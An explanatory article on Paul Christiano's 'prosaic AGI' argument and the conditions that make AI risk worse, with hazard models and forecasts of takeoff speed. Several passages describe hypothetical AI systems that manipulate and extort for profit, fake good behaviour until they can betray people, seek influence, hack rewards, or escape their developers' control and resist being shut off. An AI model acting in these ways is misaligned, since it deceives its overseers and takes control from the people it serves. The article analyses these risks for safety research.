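# What makes the development of advanced AI more dangerous: rapid progress, hard alignment, fragmented development, tense politics and hardware overhang

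## Prosaic AGI and the conditions that make it more dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do what humans can do intellectually. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in learning theory and later head of OpenAI's language-model alignment team, used the name "prosaic AGI" for AGI that engineers would build by scaling up existing methods, without learning anything fundamental about how intelligence works. He thought nobody knew how to align such a system, which means making it pursue what its developers or users intend. He thought society could probably cope for a while by keeping these systems weak or closely supervised, but with a serious risk of failure. He listed six conditions that would make failure more likely, including very fast progress and a tense political situation.

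### What building it would teach

Christiano set out the idea in his essay *Prosaic AI alignment* on 19 November 2016. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent, without confidently predicting it, because over thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of thought.

Christiano had in mind systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward whatever earned more of it. His example was an autonomous organization run by such a system to maximize profit. It might sell cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also lobby governments, manipulate people and extort money, since all of these raise profit. While such organizations are weak, ordinary law restrains them and the public probably benefits.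 Once they become too powerful for their owners or the police to control, Christiano saw no ready way to make them serve even their shareholders.

Christiano argued against relying on engineers to solve alignment once they have the system in front of them. By his definition, prosaic AGI requires no new ideas about intelligence, so building it would not supply any. Engineers would learn which approach worked, fill in many details of design and training, and collect experimental data, and he granted that all this might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. But the alignment proposals of 2016 needed more than details. They were research projects that nobody could yet write as code, whereas a programmer could already sketch a program that might become a superhuman learner if run with enough computing power.

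He also gave an upper bound on how much knowing the missing details would help. Suppose that the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown design choice, and that the most likely option has a one in four chance of being the one used. Researchers who assume that option today have a one in four chance of doing useful work, so knowing the answer in advance would speed them up at most fourfold. In general, the speedup is at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely option.

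Ten years later, Christiano's premise describes ordinary practice. Frontier developers train larger neural networks on more data with more computing power, and apply reinforcement learning to systems that have first learned from vast amounts of human text. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats compute (chips, data centers and electricity) as a frontier laboratory's main input, and cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The leading companies now plan to reach AGI this way, a possibility Christiano had to defend at odds of one in ten, though researchers still dispute whether scaling will be enough.

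Christiano's claim about learning is harder to assess. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, holds that safety researchers who work with current models get much more done than they could a few years earlier. Gan cites this as a reason for optimism but adds that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Amodei's view is also consistent with Christiano's, which allowed for a severalfold gain. By August 2019, Christiano expected researchers to learn something else from stronger systems. He said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that these systems would show whether AIs feign good behavior to betray people later, and how well simple oversight works. Researchers could have a great deal of this evidence about the size of the problem without having a solution.

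*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* disagrees on a more basic point, arguing that no single brilliant insight will make AI safe and that safety requires layers of imperfect defenses and much infrastructure, both before and after deployment. If so, much of the work cannot start until real systems exist, and Christiano underrated how much people would learn from building them.

### Restricted systems and defectors

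If prosaic AGI arrives while alignment is still unsolved, Christiano's baseline is that developers will at first behave sensibly, either refusing to let powerful systems act on their own or handicapping them enough that people keep effective control. These restrictions put the systems at a competitive disadvantage. A trading firm whose AI must wait for a human signature will lose deals to a firm whose AI can act without one.

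The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in capability, money or time by using an aligned or restricted system instead of an unrestricted one. If an aligned system did everything an unrestricted one could do at the same price, the tax would be zero and nobody would gain commercially by cheating. This is why Christiano emphasizes aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI. According to AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is more pessimistic than Christiano, would more readily settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. Doing without AI altogether would carry the highest tax. In 2021, Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked Christiano why people could not take work back from AI systems that served them badly. Christiano answered that there might be no comparably efficient alternative, which makes opting out a hard coordination problem, and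 that by then the systems might be able to stop anyone who tried.

A defector is a developer or state that drops agreed restrictions to gain an advantage. In the 2016 essay, Christiano gave two motives for defecting: skimping on the agreement brings an advantage, and some people would prefer a world that AI agents dominate. A lower alignment tax weakens only the first, commercial motive. If the systems are very powerful, the gains from defecting may be large, and he argued that even a small number of defectors may then rapidly overtake the honest majority.

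A calculation with invented numbers (not Christiano's) shows why a few defectors could be enough. In this example, businesses with restricted AI double their output every year, while defectors, who start with 1 percent of the total, double theirs every six months. The defectors catch up after about six and a half years. If they start with only 0.1 percent, they still catch up in about ten years. If they start with 1 percent but both groups grow ten times faster, they catch up in about eight months. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the gap in growth rates, which here represents the alignment tax, and only weakly on how many actors cheat at the start. The calculation also assumes that the majority does nothing about the defectors in the meantime, which a working agreement would have to change.

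Because a few users can do so much harm, Christiano called AI in this situation a "destructive technology" and compared it with nuclear weapons. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) argued that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination, but that the work still seems to have a high impact. Aligned AI would not prevent the next dangerous invention, though it might help people agree on how to handle it. In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), he suggested that technology may reach a point where one person's share of humanity's resources is enough to destroy the world.

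The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a bomb earns its owner nothing in ordinary trade, and most states have done without one. An unrestricted AI could earn money every day, for companies as well as states, so more actors would be tempted to defect and the temptation would be constant. But both technologies require a bulky physical input that outsiders can watch. Gan cites research on how regulators could detect and monitor large amounts of compute, much as inspectors track enriched uranium.

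### "A significant risk of trouble"

Christiano thought humanity could probably handle this baseline, with "a significant risk of trouble". The essay gives neither a number nor an argument for "probably", but he offered some of both in the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, where he described several "saving throws", or chances to avert disaster. There may turn out to be no serious alignment problem, though he put the odds at about two to one that there is one. If there is, people may cope with it simply by trying, or researchers may solve it on paper in advance. If all of that fails, people may decline to build AI that would destroy what they value. These chances cannot simply be multiplied, as Christiano pointed out. A society too incompetent to solve the technical problem is also more likely to fail at coordination, though strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another.

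In the same interview he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, but said he had made the number up. Two years later, he said 10 or 20 percent when talking to Filan. Both figures are averages over good and bad outcomes, and they cover only the harm from AI that is not trying to do what people want, not war, misuse or other dangers. Because no outcome can lose more than all of the future's value, an expected loss of 10 percent implies at least a 10 percent chance of some failure.

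The list of aggravating conditions comes immediately after the verdict. The situation is especially risky, Christiano wrote, if:

- AI progress is surprisingly rapid;
- the alignment problem proves surprisingly difficult;
- the political situation is tense or dysfunctional;
- other things are going wrong at the same time;
- AI development is fragmented;
- there is a large "hardware overhang", meaning roughly a stock of existing compute that would let AI scale up suddenly.

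Christiano's list takes up one sentence of the essay and ends with "and so on", so he did not intend it as complete. He did not argue for each item, but most of them fit somewhere in his baseline. Rapid progress gives an honest majority less time to notice a defector and respond. While alignment stays difficult, restriction remains the only safe course and the tax stays high, although he also thought convincing proof of the difficulty would make people more willing to hold back. Fragmentation increases the number of potential defectors, and bad politics makes an agreement harder to reach and enforce. A hardware overhang could turn a defector's small lead into a large one before anyone reacts. Other crises use up the attention and goodwill that every remedy depends on.

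Christiano attached the word "surprisingly" to the first two items. Fast progress would be less dangerous if everyone expected it, because governments and companies could prepare. Christiano himself expected fairly fast progress. He told Filan that the step from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labor obsolete would most likely take between one and five years.

### Risk factors and causes

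A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without being the catastrophe itself. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, or harm on a comparable scale. Drought, for example, is a risk factor for forest fires because it makes them more likely and more severe, even though it doesn't ignite them.

Christiano drew the distinction in a discussion of *What failure looks like*, his March 2019 essay describing two ways of losing control. In one, AI gets ever better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reported satisfaction or profit, and society gradually loses the ability to steer toward anything else. In the other, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and these behave well until people can no longer recover from a breakdown. Wei Dai replied with five further scenarios, including an economy whose AIs merge until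 a single AI runs it and turns on humanity, and a sudden takeover by an AI after a large hardware overhang has built up. Christiano answered that those two were "risk factors that compound the risks I'm describing". He wanted readers to understand failure under something like business as usual, so that they could tell an objection to the existence of any risk from an objection to exacerbating factors such as fast takeoff, war or "people being asleep at the wheel".

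Showing that AI progress will be gradual would remove one aggravating condition but leave the basic problem in place. In the essay, Christiano called fast takeoff a possible "key risk factor" but added that he was scared even if there were several years to adjust.

Wei Dai doubted that the line was clear. The merging of AIs seemed to him a separate problem from alignment, and he asked what anyone should do differently depending on how a problem was categorized. Christiano did not answer this in the thread, but the 2016 baseline suggests a reply. Reducing a risk factor, such as tension between two states, makes catastrophe less likely but leaves the underlying defect in place. Repairing the defect would greatly reduce the AI risk from the same tension, though the tension could still start an ordinary war.

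In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. *What failure looks like* argues that the unrecoverable breakdown would most likely occur during a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A war would then be the setting for the catastrophe as well as a condition that had made it more likely. On Christiano's account, the war is still a risk factor because of what follows it. People can rebuild after an ordinary war, but here they would face influence-seeking systems too capable to get rid of.

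### Hazard and probability

To say how much a condition raises the risk, one needs a way of adding up danger over time. Gan borrows one from economic models of environmental catastrophe. The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the catastrophe occurs at some point in the period is

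P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example the monthly hazard is 0.01, so the cumulative hazard H reaches 0.12 after twelve months and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened already. Calculated month by month, the chance of getting through the year is 0.99^12, or 0.886, and the exponential formula is the continuous-time equivalent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386, which would be nearly 0.08 a month if spread evenly over eighteen months.

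A risk factor can increase the cumulative hazard, H, by raising the monthly hazard or by lengthening the period of exposure. Doubling H squares the chance of survival. This nearly doubles an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, to about 21 percent, but raises a 75 percent risk only to 94 percent. The same condition therefore adds very different amounts to the probability of catastrophe, depending on how high it already was. Gan divides hazard into one part that builds up with time and another that builds up with each gain in capability, which matters for any argument about the speed of AI progress.

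The inputs are judgments and assumptions, because there have been no catastrophes to count. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about a takeoff at full speed. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing top human experts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats that figure as the upper end of a range, also runs its model at 25 percent, and cites surveys with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The results depend heavily on the starting figure. In that model, a twelve-month pause lowers 75 percent to 40, and the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard lowers 25 percent to about 10 and 5 percent to about 2. The 40 percent is also an assumption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) explains of its own calibration that the AI Futures Project gave that number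 for a regime in which developers must make a documented case for safety, and that applying it to a pause is a modeling choice.

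## Surprisingly rapid AI progress

Christiano's list begins with surprisingly rapid progress. Progress can be fast in four senses, and an argument about one may not apply to the others. AI may arrive early. The takeoff may be short, whenever it begins. Capability may jump, so that a new model does far more than its predecessor, with no intermediate models. Or progress may be faster than people expected. Each hypothetical history below has one kind of speed without the other three.

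| Kind of speed | AI automates coding | Takeoff lasts | Largest gain from one model to the next | What forecasters had expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 2027 | 15 years | small | exactly this |
| Short takeoff | 2055 | 18 months | small, but with a new model every week | exactly this |
| Jump | 2055 | 15 years | five years of ordinary progress in one training run | exactly this |
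| Surprise | 2055 | 15 years | small | automated coding in 2090 |

People usually use "short timelines" to mean that advanced AI will arrive soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accepts that an AI takeover is more likely in that case. More time would let people working on the problem gather resources and understand it better, and would give society longer to deal with the other challenges of the transition. But Forethought also expects authoritarian countries to control more of the future if AI comes late.

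A late start doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff either. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, describes a trade-off in which slowing AI down early gives more time before machines automate coding but less time during the takeoff. Whether that helps depends on which capability levels are dangerous.

Jumps are easy to confuse with short takeoffs because both look sudden in calendar time. In a short takeoff, capability can rise smoothly with each added unit of computing power and research effort and still shoot up within weeks if automated researchers multiply the effort. Developers could in principle foresee such a rise by tracking these inputs, but tracking them would not warn of a jump in capability relative to the inputs.

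### How speed could raise the risk

One argument is that rapid progress is dangerous because safety research takes time and carries over from one model to the next, and a shorter takeoff leaves fewer months for it before the most dangerous models exist. This assumes that safety research keeps its old pace while everything else speeds up, which is doubtful. Safety researchers also write code and run experiments, so AI that automates those tasks should help them. According to the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent. But this was a single project, which Anthropic ran with its own models on a problem where it could score progress.

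If AI sped up safety and capability research equally, developers would reach each level of capability knowing as much about safety as they would on a slower path. The shorter time would then matter only for work that AI cannot speed up, such as observing a system over a long deployment or getting people to understand a result well enough to rely on it.

A second argument is that rapid progress leaves developers fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. They find some failures only after a model has been in use for a while, and they can correct the next model only if they have not already built it. In Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff, capability rises slowly for a year and then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months. If developers needed three months with each AI model to find its failures, they would get about five rounds of correction in the lower half of the range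 and one in the upper half, where mistakes do the most harm.

Thousands of AI testers working in parallel could shorten each round of testing, provided that the testers are reliable. The Institute for Progress argues that companies already struggle to monitor and control new models, citing cybersecurity incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026. It expects companies' controls to fall further behind if progress becomes much faster. The incidents directly support the claim about current struggles, and the prediction is a reasonable inference because the companies had these problems at today's pace.

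Public institutions also need time to prepare for new capabilities, and the danger is greatest where attackers can use one before defenders can respond. The Institute for Progress cites research in which AI models outperformed human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures, and notes that a countermeasure against an engineered virus might come too late. When such capabilities arrive in quick succession, institutions have less time to prepare for each one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

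Institutions don't have to be slow, however. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make companies slow frontier development now, with essentially no further preparation. A government would still have to recognize when to act, and the Institute for Progress considers policymakers poorly equipped to measure or forecast the pace of AI research.

The main objection to the argument about institutions is that even when laboratories move fast, companies and governments take years to adopt new technology, which gives everyone else time to adjust. AI researchers seem to expect such a delay. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires economic deployment. Different wordings of the same question can shift such answers by ten to fifteen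 years, much less than the 69-year difference between these two.

Slow adoption protects well against sudden unemployment or economic upheaval, but does little to stop an AI from escaping control inside the company that built it, since that can happen without any customers using the AI. Automated research would also widen the gap between the AI a company uses internally and what the public has seen, so outsiders might have less warning.

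Finally, speed makes a small lead more valuable. If two laboratories followed the path in Gan's scenario three months apart, the leader would be ahead by about 4 percent of the whole capability range at the start of the takeoff and by about 51 percent when it finished. This strengthens the motive to abandon restrictions, as Christiano's defectors do. But the lead is this valuable only if the leader can keep its advantage to itself. The AI Futures Project doubts that American companies could, because their security would not stop a determined state from stealing their models. Racing ahead might then give China the same capabilities soon afterward.

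### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

These mechanisms pull on the risk in different ways, and only a model can show how they add up. Gan writes the monthly hazard of catastrophe as

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt] · e^(−S).

Here λ(t) is the hazard at time t, and F is the capability of the most advanced model. F is 0 when AI fully automates software engineering and 1 when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The pace of progress is dF/dt, the capability gained per month.

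State hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of having a model of capability F in the world. The longer the model operates, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. It is k(F) for each unit of capability gained, and multiplying k(F) by the pace of progress gives the step hazard per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains once developers apply that knowledge. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves both kinds of hazard.

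Suppose a laboratory halves its speed at every level of capability but keeps adding safety knowledge at the same monthly rate. It spends twice as many months at each level, so the state hazard that builds up there doubles, before counting any protection. The total step hazard for each capability gain stays the same, because the monthly hazard halves but lasts twice as long. The laboratory also has twice as long to learn before it reaches any given level, so S doubles and the fraction of the hazard that remains falls from e^(−S) to e^(−2S).

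In Gan's scenario, state and step hazard are equal at full speed. Halving the speed doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so the total rises by half. The extra knowledge multiplies that total by e^(−S), giving a net factor of 1.5·e^(−S) at each capability level. The slower path is therefore safer when S at full speed exceeds ln 1.5, or about 0.41. That threshold would be 0.69 if all the hazard were state hazard, and zero if it were all step hazard.

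A full-speed laboratory in this scenario has accumulated 0.41 of safety knowledge after about five months. Halving the speed thus makes the earliest part of the takeoff more dangerous and the rest safer. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard on the full-speed path comes in the last three months. Over the whole path, with Gan's inputs, halving the speed cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to about 0.57 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 43 percent.

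The result reverses if safety research achieves nothing. If the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, halving the speed would multiply the cumulative hazard by 1.5 and raise the risk to 87.5 percent. The two paths are equally dangerous when safety research is about 30 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

These calculations understate the danger of speed by leaving out the argument from trial and error. In the equation, step hazard depends on how far capability moves, not on how much time developers have between models to learn from mistakes. The calculations may also overstate the danger, because they assume that safety knowledge accumulates at a steady monthly rate, although Gan has capability research speeding up 28-fold over the takeoff. If AI accelerated safety research just as much, slowing down would help far less.

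### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

Gan takes the central numbers from the AI Futures Project, which says it is "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty" and offers the figures "for the sake of example". In the example, outside assessors judge that a takeoff at full speed would last a year and a half and carry the 75 percent risk. They estimate that a government cap on the risk each company may run would cut this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread across three frontier companies, the 40 percent averages roughly 1 percent per company per month.

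To turn these judgments into a model, Gan treats the cap as a twelve-month delay at the start of the takeoff and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk that much. Each month of research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The half-speed result of 43 percent depends on that figure, so it assumes that the AI Futures Project is right about the value of delay and cannot be used as evidence for that view. The equal split between state and step hazard and the concentration of danger near the end are also Gan's illustrative choices.

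The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own example is alarming. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic aircraft failure per flight hour. The project's proposal would tolerate about a one in a hundred chance per company per month of something far worse, and the project thinks even this might be extremely hard to achieve.

### When slower progress is more dangerous

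Slower AI progress can be more dangerous because people face some hazards for as long as they wait. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called these state risks and distinguished them from step risks, which come from a dangerous transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk, and adds that delaying superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, also leaves humanity exposed to other dangerous technologies. Superintelligence might reduce all these dangers if people could keep it under control.

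*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the general case for acceleration. Faster technological progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes society richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. The paper concludes that speeding up all sectors together usually raises the risk in the short run but lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. The later version (2025) finds that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

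Their 2024 conclusion applies to an acceleration that affects all sectors equally, which would bring protective technologies forward along with dangerous ones. Christiano worries that AI capability will advance faster than alignment and the institutions that have to manage AI. Someone could accept the case for general technological growth and still want AI capability to advance more slowly than AI safety.

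The risk from rapid progress also depends on how step hazard responds to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explain that bringing risky experiments forward leaves the total risk of the transition unchanged. But if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds to the risk. Suppose monthly step hazard grows with the square of the speed. Doubling the speed then quadruples the monthly hazard and halves the number of months, so the hazard from the same capability gain doubles. Going slower would reduce step hazard and increase state hazard, and with no safety learning the safest speed would be the one at which the two are equal. The need for trial and error between models is one reason to expect such a pattern, but nobody has measured it for AI.

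In Gan's model, an extra month at the current capability level increases total risk if that month's state hazard exceeds the hazard removed by the safety knowledge gained. The hazard removed is the knowledge gained multiplied by the cumulative hazard still to come. At the start of the takeoff, a month of research adds 0.086 of knowledge and 1.386 of hazard lies ahead, so the extra month removes about 0.119 of hazard. It adds only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous. From month 15.9, an extra month adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model has itself become dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. This calculation assumes that the laboratory then resumes exactly the path it would otherwise have followed.

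The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite view on timing and would most like to slow down late in the takeoff. It argues that each month would be worth more then, because going too quickly is most dangerous at that stage and more capable AIs could help with alignment and governance. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also favors, under many assumptions, reaching AGI quickly and then waiting briefly before full deployment. The disagreement depends largely on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether early lessons still apply to them. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and that half the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time for a year of extra safety work moves from the very beginning to month 9.2.

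If researchers learn nothing from safety research, slowing down during the takeoff always raises the risk in Gan's model, leaving aside complications from the buildup of unused computing power. A cap that cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of a laboratory's compute extends the takeoff from 18 to 30 months and adds 5.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Requiring companies to do their AI research with older models adds more, 16.8 points, because much of the added time comes near the end of the takeoff, when the models are most dangerous.

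Bostrom's main argument for haste is that people die while they wait. About 170,000 die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If the resulting medicine could extend those 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

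That comparison is between launching now and never launching. When delay can make AI safer, the best waiting time in Bostrom's models is usually short, and seldom ten years or more unless the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly. Very fast safety progress favors an early launch because the risk soon falls far enough. Very slow progress also favors one, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. But if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all, the best choice is never to launch.

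Whether delaying advanced AI is worthwhile depends on whose survival counts. In Damon Binder's simple timing model, which Bostrom summarizes, waiting stops being worthwhile when the proportional gain in safety falls to the level of the background hazard, the risk of death or extinction from other causes. If a year's delay cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 19 percent, the chance of avoiding one would rise from 80 to 81 percent, a proportional gain of 1.25 percent. A person with an average of 40 years left has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in that year, and so would do better without the delay. But if humanity faced a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction from other causes, the same delay would improve its prospects of survival.

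Bostrom's paper takes only the first view, that of people now alive. In the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to analyze which timing minimizes existential risk but left this out because the text was getting too long. His argument therefore gives existing people a strong reason to want AI soon, but it does not show whether rapid progress makes catastrophe less likely, which is the question Christiano's condition raises.

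### How fast AI has progressed

The most familiar measure of the pace of AI progress is the time horizon, from the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The Institute for Progress reports that time horizons for software engineering double roughly every seven months, but that rate fits the whole period since 2019 better than recent years. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates by others are closer to four months. A one-hour horizon would reach sixteen hours in 28 months if it doubled every seven months, and in 16 months if it doubled every four.

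METR can no longer follow the trend with much confidence. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of its tests, and it warned that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A further acceleration or a slowdown could therefore go unnoticed for a while. Even a reliable time horizon would mostly measure software engineering ability, not how well a model judges which experiments are worth running.

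The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, points to a steadier pace. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. According to the Institute for Progress, Epoch's tests showed no further speedup as of August 2026, whereas Anthropic's own benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend line. Epoch's result deserves more weight as a measure of the whole field, because Epoch is independent of the developers it compares. Anthropic may still have measured a real speedup in its own models, whose capabilities can differ from one another and from the field's.

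Sudden jumps in AI capability are hard to establish because steady improvement can look abrupt. A model must often get every step of a task right to pass a test. If a task has ten steps, a model with an 80 percent chance of success at each step completes it about 11 percent of the time, while a model with a 95 percent chance completes it about 60 percent of the time. Developers also release models at intervals and may use far more computing power for the next one, so smooth progress can look like a series of jumps when there are few models to measure.

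Another reason to expect few jumps in overall capability is that AI progress combines many separate improvements, and a breakthrough in one area tends to leave another holding back the whole. Jumps in particular skills are more plausible. The Institute for Progress describes the release of Claude Mythos as a significant jump in cybersecurity and asks readers to imagine gains of that size every week or every day. Each would catch defenders unprepared even if overall capability grew smoothly.

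### Whether the pace has been surprising

Changes in forecasts are a more direct measure of whether people have been surprised. Sarma and colleagues found that expected dates for AGI have moved earlier across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date in surveys of AI researchers for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. A forecaster who makes good use of the evidence should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so a series of revisions toward earlier dates suggests that many past forecasts placed AGI too far in the future.

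The methods behind this evidence are not fully independent, because forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also note that too few forecasts have resolved to show whose predictions deserve trust, so moving a date earlier does not prove that the new date is right. Forecasts sometimes move later, too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI had shrunk from about fifty years to about five, counting from 2025, which implied a date around 2030. In late July 2026, the site's forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032.

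Almost all these forecasts are about when advanced AI will arrive. They provide little information about how long the takeoff will last, which matters more to the arguments about safety research and the value of a lead. Rapid progress may also surprise people less now. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling on the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI development, and the Institute for Progress notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. If that happened on schedule, it would hardly surprise insiders, but a government that had planned around the survey medians could still be unprepared.

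### Whether AI research will accelerate itself

The takeoff will be short only if AI speeds up AI research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. There is stronger evidence that AI can automate this research than that it will accelerate progress. Anthropic's researchers found that their models now do much better on a task that involves speeding up AI training than people working within a fixed amount of time. The Institute for Progress cites a simple METR forecast in which AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, but adds that even complete automation might only sustain the current rate of progress.

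*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as progress whose growth rate would keep rising without any increase in outside inputs, such as human labor or training compute. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which the paper defines mathematically as capability becoming infinite in finite time. A self-sustaining acceleration does not require AI to replace every human researcher.

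Two feedback loops matter in their basic model. Better algorithms can make further algorithms easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which then helps to find more algorithms. The strength of each loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another, and for a loop with several links the elasticities multiply. Writing A for the efficiency of algorithms, Ȧ for the rate at which researchers improve it, and C for AI capability, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

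ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1.

For the growth rate of algorithms to rise with fixed labor and compute, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent. Suppose a 1 percent improvement raises that rate by 0.4 percent directly and also raises AI capability by 0.5 percent. If each 1 percent increase in capability raises the rate by another 0.8 percent, the indirect effect through AI is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4 percent. The total is 0.8 percent, which is less than 1 percent, so the growth rate would gradually fall even though AI was helping.

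Cunningham and colleagues apply a version of this condition to real data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the current increase is about 9 percent per point, based on reported gains in engineers' productivity since the launch of coding agents. If these increases compounded steadily, a ten-point gain would multiply research productivity by about 2.4 at the 9 percent rate and by about 4 at the 15 percent threshold.

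This is a rough calculation, and both the data and the model are very uncertain. Reports of how much faster engineers work may be a poor guide to how much faster research advances. If coding took up half of a research project, AI that made coding instantaneous would only halve the project's length. Computing power for experiments, good data and human judgment about which ideas to pursue could all become bottlenecks. The model also allows for AI that improves rapidly on AI research benchmarks but more slowly at the broader work that affects the rest of the economy.

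Cunningham and colleagues are not reassured by the gap between 9 and 15 percent, because the return appears to be rising and could soon cross the threshold. Even below the threshold, capability can keep rising quickly, because AI companies are adding labor and compute, which the test holds fixed. This can continue for as long as the companies can get enough electricity and capital.

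## Alignment that proves surprisingly difficult

The second condition on Christiano's list is that alignment proves surprisingly difficult. How fast AI can safely advance depends on how hard it is to align. Researchers might need far longer than expected to find a method, or they might find one that works but has a high alignment tax. Failures might also stay invisible until people can no longer correct them.

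These difficulties can occur separately. A method might take fifteen years to find and then cost nothing to run. A developer could adopt a crude method today by having a person approve everything its system does, but that would slow the system down. A defect might never show up in tests on weaker systems, yet take only an afternoon to repair once somebody noticed it.

### How difficulty raises the risk

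In Christiano's baseline, developers restrict their systems for as long as alignment remains unsolved, so slow research extends the period in which somebody might defect. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a defector causing a catastrophe is 1 percent each month. The total risk would be about 21 percent if researchers solved alignment in two years and about 70 percent if they took ten.

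Finding an alignment method ends this period only if developers use it. If an aligned system does a fifth less work for the same money, developers still have an incentive to run an unaligned one, and any agreement not to do so has to last indefinitely. Whether competitors would accept that cost depends partly on how many there are.

Alignment failures that are hard to detect slow research, because researchers improve a method by seeing where it fails. They also make restrictions less likely, because developers restrict only the systems they believe to be dangerous, and regulators have trouble justifying rules against a danger that nobody can demonstrate.

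In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture debated how visible failures would be. In the transcript Conjecture published, Alfour argued that alignment is hard because its central concepts are abstract, and people are bad at getting useful feedback on abstract work. He also expected methods that work in the laboratory to fail outside it. For example, a model that can take notes on the internet might store information where tools for reading its internal workings would not find it.

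Reward hacking means earning a high reward in ways the designers did not intend. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study it in advance and clearly measure whether their remedies work. He was less confident about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue a different goal later. If that turned out to be a real problem, he saw a better than even chance of studying it in the same way. He also recommended methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic. If a method depends on understanding a model's internal workings, researchers can test that understanding on today's models.

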